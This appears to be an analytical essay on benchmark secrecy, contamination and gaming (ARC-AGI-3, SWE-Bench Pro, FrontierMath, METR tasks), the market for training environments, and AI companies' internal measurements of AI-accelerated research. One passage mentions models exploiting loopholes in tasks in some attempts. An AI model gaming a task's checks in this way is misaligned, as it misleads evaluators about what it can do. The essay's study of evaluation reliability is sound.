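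ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train freely on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the scores also converge when models get better. If a model scores 60% on the public set and 50% on the semi-private set, a successor with 16 times the odds of success on each will score 96% and 94%, shrinking the gap from ten points to two without any leak. Training on tasks that resemble the semi-private ones could also narrow the gap.

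Outsiders can't tell which of the two sets is harder, because checking requires access to both. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation described the public environments of ARC-AGI-3 as easier than the private ones for both people and AI. It now describes the public environments as harder than the semi-private set, on which it expects models to score higher. Test results may have changed its view.

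Scale AI relies on copyleft licences as well as secrecy to keep its test tasks out of training data. These licences oblige anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the published tasks come from 11 open-source projects with such licences. Scale thinks developers have very likely left this code out of their training data, but outsiders can't confirm this. The 858 held-out tasks come from 12 other copyleft projects, according to Scale Labs. Scale hasn't published these tasks, but anyone can download the projects' code, including later fixes, so a model may have been trained on the answer to a task even if nobody leaked it.

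The held-out tasks are still useful for comparing generations of models. Suppose one generation scores 40% on the public tasks and 35% on the held-out ones, and the next scores 60% and 42%. A gain of 20 points on the public tasks but only 7 on the held-out ones would be a good reason to suspect contamination. A gap within a single generation would be weaker evidence, because the 12 held-out projects may be harder than the 11 public ones.

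The 276 commercial tasks are better protected because they come from the private code of 18 companies that have formal agreements with Scale AI. Scale publishes models' scores on these tasks but not the code, so nobody else can repeat or correct the measurements. Scale also sells training data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the companies whose models it tests. That is a good reason to want an outside check, though it isn't evidence of a leak.

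METR withholds most of its tasks but has published a description of every task in its HCAST collection. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argues that these descriptions are enough for a company to lengthen its models' measured time horizon. The company could buy similar tasks, such as cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, from firms that sell training data. It might also lengthen the time horizon unintentionally, since it wants its models to have those skills anyway.

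The post counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. If METR used only those tasks, with a β of 1, raising a model's successes from 7 to 9 would multiply its time horizon by 1.8. The real effect would be smaller because METR fits its curve to all the tasks. A researcher behind METR's original paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks are near the top of his list of ways people misread time horizons. Any two tasks matter less in METR's larger January 2026 suite, but its new tasks also came from HCAST, so the published descriptions probably cover many of them.

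### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to its problems, which are secret from nearly everyone else. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because their contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it presented its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but not OpenAI's access to the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

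This omission mattered because OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Critics raised the matter on LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and Epoch acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced the result. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

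In January 2025 Epoch set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. bruce pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum (*bruce's shortform*) that the 50-problem holdout did not exist yet, so it had not served as a check on o3's score.

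There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but a holdout of 50 problems would be a weak test of whether it did. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, its scores on the 250 exposed problems and the 50 held-out ones could differ by up to 13 points by chance, so a smaller unfair advantage would go unnoticed. OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

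In November 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still listed OpenAI as having "exclusive access to a subset" of the 338 problems. Exclusive access is worse for comparing companies than a public leak, which all of them could use. Sponsors don't have to be given such access. ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies but does not let donors see its withheld tasks.

### What AI companies pay for tasks

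AI companies need far more tasks for training than evaluators need for tests. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Several of the figures they report come from only one or two people, but few other accounts of this market are as detailed.

The sellers include specialised start-ups and older data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which can quickly assemble large teams of experts. AI companies also build many environments themselves, partly to avoid paying the suppliers' profit margin and to keep their training plans confidential. The trade began with mathematics and programming, and demand is now growing for office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records.

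| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | up to about $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which it can reuse for later models, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. At the usual price of $20,000 each, 200 replicas would cost $4 million. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. It is unclear whether Anthropic spent that much. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, but it is far less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in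 2026.

Companies pay for good tasks because bad ones waste computation. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. Mechanize has an interest in persuading companies to buy expensive tasks, and a developer may pay less than $15 per million tokens to run its own models. Even at $5, five runs would cost $800 per task, more than the price of some tasks.

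The highest task prices are close to the cost of making a long test task. At the rates METR has used, a 40-hour task costs about $18,000 to make and another $36,000 to time people doing it. An AI company can skip the timing because it only needs to know whether each attempt succeeded.

Training and testing also require tasks of similar difficulty. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reached about 70%. Test items are most informative when a model passes them about half the time, which is within that range. A task that every model fails is more useful to evaluators, who can keep it for later models, than to a company that needs training material now.

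### Effects on public tests

This trade may draw skilled people away from evaluators. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best task-writers are probably the people who create benchmarks that others use. An employee of one start-up estimated that it received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. AI companies can also easily outbid a nonprofit.

That makes competition for experts plausible, but the interviews don't mention any evaluator that lost its staff or gave up a test because of it. One founder thought that finding experts wasn't especially hard, and that the real difficulty was managing them and checking their work. If so, evaluators are most likely to run short of experienced supervisors.

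Exclusive contracts are better documented. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller who could get $1,000 for a task from each of three companies would earn more by selling it exclusively to one for $4,000. An evaluator who wanted the task for a secret test would also need exclusive rights, so they would have to match the higher price.

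The claim that the hardest tasks go to exclusive buyers and would otherwise have become tests is only an inference. Many of these tasks would not exist without an AI company's money. The evidence that tests are turned into training tasks is more direct. Prime Intellect, which pays people to build environments, has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks.

The most serious worry is that companies train on tasks that resemble the tests, so scores rise without a matching general gain. The ARC Prize Foundation has shown that preparing for a test can have this effect. It hired researchers to write scaffolds and showed them only three public ARC-AGI-3 environments. Results on the other public environments were extremely uneven. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but left it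 at 0% on another. This example involves special software rather than special training, but the model was the same in both cases.

Claude Opus 5 may be an example of the same effect from training. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, but Anthropic had developed it after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 roughly tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Witness, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that genre of puzzle.

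Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one poor result might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. The two tests' scores may not be comparable either, because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, which can turn a modest improvement into a large jump in score. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, while one that needs one and a half times as many scores 44%. The uneven gains are documented, but Anthropic hasn't explained what caused them.

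Targeted training may also lead to broader ability in time. The Decoder reports that Ning expects puzzle games to follow the same path as programming, where developers first did well on a few standard tests and then trained their models on a much wider range of work. If that happens, scores on the main test will rise first and overstate progress until ability on other tasks catches up.

### What evaluators gain, and how long secrecy helps

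Evaluators can also benefit from the market. Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for resistance to cheating more consistently than any other quality, and achieving it takes many rounds of repair. A company that trains on a task also sees far more attempts at it than an evaluator does. If a model uses a loophole in 2% of its attempts, METR's usual six runs have an 11% chance of revealing it, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. People who learn to close such loopholes at a training-data firm can later write better tests. But the faults often stay hidden because companies rarely publish the tasks they buy.

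It's less clear that secrecy makes a benchmark last. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on that set with the same simple software that ARC Prize gives every model, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. Akhtar and colleagues' comparison of public and private benchmarks adds weak evidence that secrecy doesn't make benchmarks last longer. Secrecy still makes a high score more believable.

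### Making secret tests easier to check

Evaluators could publish their tasks once the best models have mastered them, so that outsiders can check the answer keys and repeat the old measurements. Evaluators lose less by doing this when progress is fast, because a task may separate the leading models for only a year and has little use as a secret after that. But they need to keep some old tasks secret to link scores on new suites to scores on earlier ones. Developers can also imitate published tasks, so the next set has to be different.

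Releasing a sample of the current tasks lets outsiders inspect some of them sooner. The sample has to be random and fairly large for outsiders to infer much about the rest. ARC Prize chose its public environments to introduce the format, so outsiders can learn little from them about the quality of the secret ones. Even if 12 randomly chosen problems were all sound, up to 22% of the rest could still be faulty.

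Replacing tasks regularly gives them less time to leak. ARC Prize aims to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year. Scale can use its held-out tasks to check whether developers have overfitted to the public ones. The main drawback is the cost of making new tasks.

Epoch AI has much less reason to hide its unsolved mathematics problems, because they have no answer key to leak. It includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify, according to *About FrontierMath*.

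An independent organisation could also hold the tasks, so that no AI company owned them or saw the solutions. This would have prevented the main problem with FrontierMath. The questions would still be sent to the developer's servers during a test, unless the developer let the organisation run the model on other computers. Few companies would willingly hand over their most valuable software.

A custodian could still let independent specialists inspect a random sample of the tasks and publish how many were faulty. ARC Prize already has an academic panel that reviews its methods, though not every result. An audit of 60 randomly chosen problems from the old version of FrontierMath would probably have found errors in about 25. Readers could then have treated the scores with more caution well before June 2026, and the problems would have stayed secret.

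## Measurements made inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence that public tests lack, from models they haven't released and from records of what happens when their own researchers give agents real work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed some of it. Their figures cover much of the untidy work that benchmarks leave out, but the companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders can repeat almost none of the measurements.

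### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

TheZvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in each area of training, staff numbers, lines of code and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, but these excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic occasionally withheld information. METR worked most closely with two employees whom it considered the company's best-informed researchers on the question. They probably helped METR avoid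 mistakes, but this also meant METR relied partly on the company it was assessing to interpret the data.

Three of the unreleased models were recent. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few scores link them to Epoch AI's public data. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, by this measure,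 Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts about the index itself. METR warns that the index uses easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, Infobae reports.

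A speed-up ratio also depends on the pace in the earlier period. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal pace was 13 points, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

Anthropic may also have sped up partly because it was catching up with its competitors. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration visible in the public record. Suppose a company starts a year six points behind the best model and catches up by the end, while the frontier rises by its usual 14 points. The company gains 20 points, which is over 40% faster than the frontier, although the frontier hasn't sped up. Catching up is a less convincing explanation for gains after a company reaches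 the front. Whether it explains much of METR's result depends on how far ahead the three unreleased models were, and outsiders can't test them.

The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. TheZvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace.

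Adding unreleased models can make progress appear to speed up somewhat if the analyst dates them differently from released ones. Suppose progress is steady at 14 points a year, and the analyst dates older models by their release but the newest by the end of their training, two months earlier. This adds 2.3 points to the last year's gain and makes progress look 17% faster. That error is large enough to matter, but too small to make the pace appear to double.

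### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but says this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI the pace would have risen by about 20%. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them.

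Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, about double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress.

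The two numbers could still both be right. Suppose AI makes employees 12 times as fast at 55% of the work needed to improve a model and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take 100 days would take 45 days for the unaided part and about 5 for the aided part, so the company would move about twice as fast. If AI made employees only six times as fast at that 55%, the work would take about 54 days, so going from six to 12 times as fast saves only four or five days. In this example, the company can't get much faster unless AI also helps with the other 45%.

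METR reports no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mostly by assisting them, rather than by making fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If they do, future growth may be faster than past growth suggests.

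The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. TheZvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result, though it doesn't make the measurement more exact.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that there were redactions, and to tell readers whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

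Some of these conclusions are easier for readers to check than others. The 1.9-fold estimate has a published interval, and anyone can compare it with the public scores of Anthropic's released models. The 80% attributed to AI is harder to assess. Interviews and polls are consistent with a large effect, but they could hardly produce such a definite figure on their own. The conclusion about bottlenecks matters most for whether progress will slow, but it is the hardest to check because, according to TheZvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

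Publishing all the evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, but outsiders could have argued for a different interpretation. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. NDTV mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

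Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give other developers "a roadmap", increasing the risks that worry METR.

The argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but it isn't a reason to prevent a second team of reviewers, bound by the same confidentiality, from checking METR's reading of the evidence. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold so much. TheZvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions, relays Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

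### METR's record as a critic

METR's independence matters because readers have to take so much on trust. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next study has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. McCandlish says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, which can be true even though Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish.

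METR's earlier reviews are better evidence of independence than either side's assurances. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small, with answer options that were too coarse and questions that were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative in its summary. METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

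METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in that report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Outsiders could check part of that reasoning, but they lacked access to much of the evidence for Anthropic's original argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that argument relied substantially on unpublished test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey.

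METR criticised Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration under way, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

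These reviews show that METR publicly contradicts Anthropic on matters that embarrass the company. They are less informative about the November estimate, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public may welcome a finding of rapid progress. They also can't show whether METR would have reached the same figure if Anthropic had no control over which data METR saw.

### OpenAI's records of agents at work

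OpenAI published its own figures, first in a report on 6 September that covered work from January to July, then in an update on 18 November that extended the record to October with a revised method. The debate centers on the success rates in the update. From March to October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The tasks are assignments that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work, not tasks chosen because a program could score them. This makes them more realistic than METR's tasks but harder to measure. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, instead of timing someone doing it. The success rates are estimates too, and errors in them can distort the trend. If the judging process wrongly passed one failed attempt in ten, the reported rise from 13% to 35% on the longer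 tasks would correspond to a true rise from 3% to 28%. The errors would inflate both rates but make the improvement look smaller, because false successes would make up most of the early total.

Such errors are plausible, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data had needed human intervention. The November report, however, describes the agents as completing tasks on their own. Anyone combining figures from the two reports could therefore mistake a change in the definition of success for a change in the models.

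Success varied widely by the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for systems that serve models | 25% |

Some of these are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap. The spread still means the average depends on which tasks people delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

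A rough calculation suggests that such changes are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 25% to 46%. Suppose the models hadn't improved and agents did only two kinds of work: monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, and coding serving systems, where they succeeded 25% of the time. For the average to rise that much, monitoring would have to grow from none of the delegated work to 39% of it. That would be an extreme change in seven months, though researchers could also have learned to pick easier tasks within each kind.

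The mix of tasks may equally have shifted toward harder work. People tend to give a better assistant more difficult jobs, and Help Net Security reports that researchers were assigning agents longer and more complex tasks. If the tasks did get harder, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI could check by keeping a sample of tasks from March, restoring the files as they were then, and giving the same tasks to each new model.

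OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, and for each of the heaviest tenth of users it would have cost $23,000 or more. These figures measure input, so they don't show whether the agents produced much more research or ran more experiments of less value.

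Surveys suggest that the researchers find the agents useful. In one survey, researchers said what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In a smaller survey, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but such lopsided answers suggest that the researchers don't consider the agents a nuisance.

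People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Other teams credited people with all the ideas. This is a small amount of testimony, but it concerns judgement, which success rates on assigned tasks can't measure.

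OpenAI's figures for the finished models show a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% higher than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

The comparisons use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own pace in an earlier period, part of which predates reasoning models, while OpenAI's 16.4 is measured against an industry frontier that had already sped up. OpenAI also had less room to catch up, and it paused some of its reinforcement learning in 2026. Even so, METR's doubling applies to only one company, and the OpenAI evidence gives little reason to think the whole industry has doubled its pace.

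### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads the chart as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the agents are improving.

Naam puts OpenAI's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward because some failures may come from ambiguous instructions, impossible assignments or faulty tools rather than from the model. Both companies' horizons are short (9 and 16 minutes), so a quirk in how one firm records tasks is less likely to explain the low figures. But the firms' methods may share faults that comparing their results wouldn't reveal.

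Naam compares these horizons with the ones that the models' ECI scores would predict on METR's scale. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI (just under nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (just over six hours). Both predictions extrapolate beyond METR's results.

The people whose charts Naam criticises had anticipated part of the gap. METR knew that experts familiar with a project could be as much as ten times faster than the people it had timed, and Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned of a significant difference between benchmark times and real ones. So a low horizon inside OpenAI doesn't by itself refute a forecast about METR-style tasks.

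But the original AI 2027 forecast also looks wrong on METR's scale. In its fast scenario, published in 2025, models would by now be completing METR-style software tasks that take people months. Two working months are about 334 hours, so if the forecast referred to 80% success, as Naam's comparison does, it was nearly 40 times too high even against the extrapolated nine hours. The authors have since revised it.

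Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time to establish a trend, and OpenAI restricted some of its training during that period. The claim also depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

### Fast growth or almost none

Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that grew from 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, but an 80% horizon that grew only from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are illustrative, because each month's curve is fitted to only two points and every task is assigned the geometric midpoint of its group's range of lengths. The 50% horizon grew more because the curve became flatter. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March, but reduced them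 by only a little over a third in October.

Naam's own estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but the match is partly luck, because he adjusted for faulty assignments and this calculation does not adjust for them. OpenAI's charts show success at several task lengths, so he had more data than two groups of long tasks.

Small changes to the data have little effect on the 50% horizon but a large one on the 80% horizon.

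| Assumption | 50% horizon in October | 80% horizon in October | Growth of 80% horizon since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as reported | 133 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| October success on longer tasks was 31%, not 35% | 143 minutes | 32 minutes | 2.5-fold |
| October success on longer tasks was 39%, not 35% | 115 minutes | 4 minutes | fell by two-thirds |
| One task in ten was impossible in both months | 180 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7-fold |

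Counterintuitively, a higher success rate on longer tasks lowers the 80% horizon here, because it flattens the curve and the 80% point lies far outside the data. Chance alone could move the reported 35% by four percentage points unless OpenAI judged more than about 550 tasks in that group. Errors in estimating task lengths or judging success could move it further. The results for the two published groups therefore aren't enough to establish that the 80% horizon stood still. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence, because they would let an evaluator measure the 80% horizon directly.

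The last row shows why Naam's adjustment for faulty tasks is necessary. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, agents must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing the impossible tasks raises the October horizon by more than half and shortens the doubling time from 19 months to about 9.

The gap between OpenAI's work and METR's trend grows at either success rate. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so it fell behind by a factor of about 1.5. Its 80% horizon fell behind by a factor of nearly three, based on the reported rates. Naam is probably right that real work lagged further behind in this period. The size of this lag is uncertain, but the 50% figures are incompatible with a standstill.

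Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task. If a researcher needs 20 minutes to instruct it and check the result, the attempt saves about an hour on average. If instructing and checking take two hours, the attempt loses more than half an hour. A researcher who can check results quickly benefits from agents with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success, and can benefit more as the agents' 50% horizon grows. An agent that has to work unsupervised needs a success rate well above 80%.

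METR found that most of the help came from agents assisting people, who can discard bad results. Anthropic's doubling is therefore compatible with short 80% horizons. The same data give less support to forecasts that agents will soon run research without human supervision.

### What outsiders can check

None of these sources lets a reader start from the tasks and arrive at the conclusion.

| Source | Tasks | Scoring | Raw results | Conclusions |
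|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Mostly internal benchmarks | General method of the index, but not scoring on internal tests | Growth estimates and summaries; much of the key evidence redacted | Index growth partly, through released models; AI's share and bottlenecks hardly at all |
| OpenAI | Internal assignments | OpenAI's own estimates of task length and success | Rates by task length and kind of work, not individual attempts | Outsiders can recalculate horizons, but can't correct for changes in the task mix |
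| Google | Internal assignments | Google's own assessment | One chart for one period | The current level can be compared with OpenAI's; growth can't be measured |
| Naam | The companies' tasks | His adjustments, which he explains in an appendix | The companies' published rates and public benchmark scores | Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic and change its assumptions |

Critics use OpenAI's data so much partly because they are the easiest to argue with. Companies that publish little detail, like Anthropic, escape this kind of criticism. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to report indicators of AI-driven progress, and a common format would make evasion harder. The format would need to include at least the number of tasks in each group, success rates for short tasks as well as long ones, and results on a sample that stays the same when the models change. None of these would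 reveal how a company trains its models. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic also planned to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.
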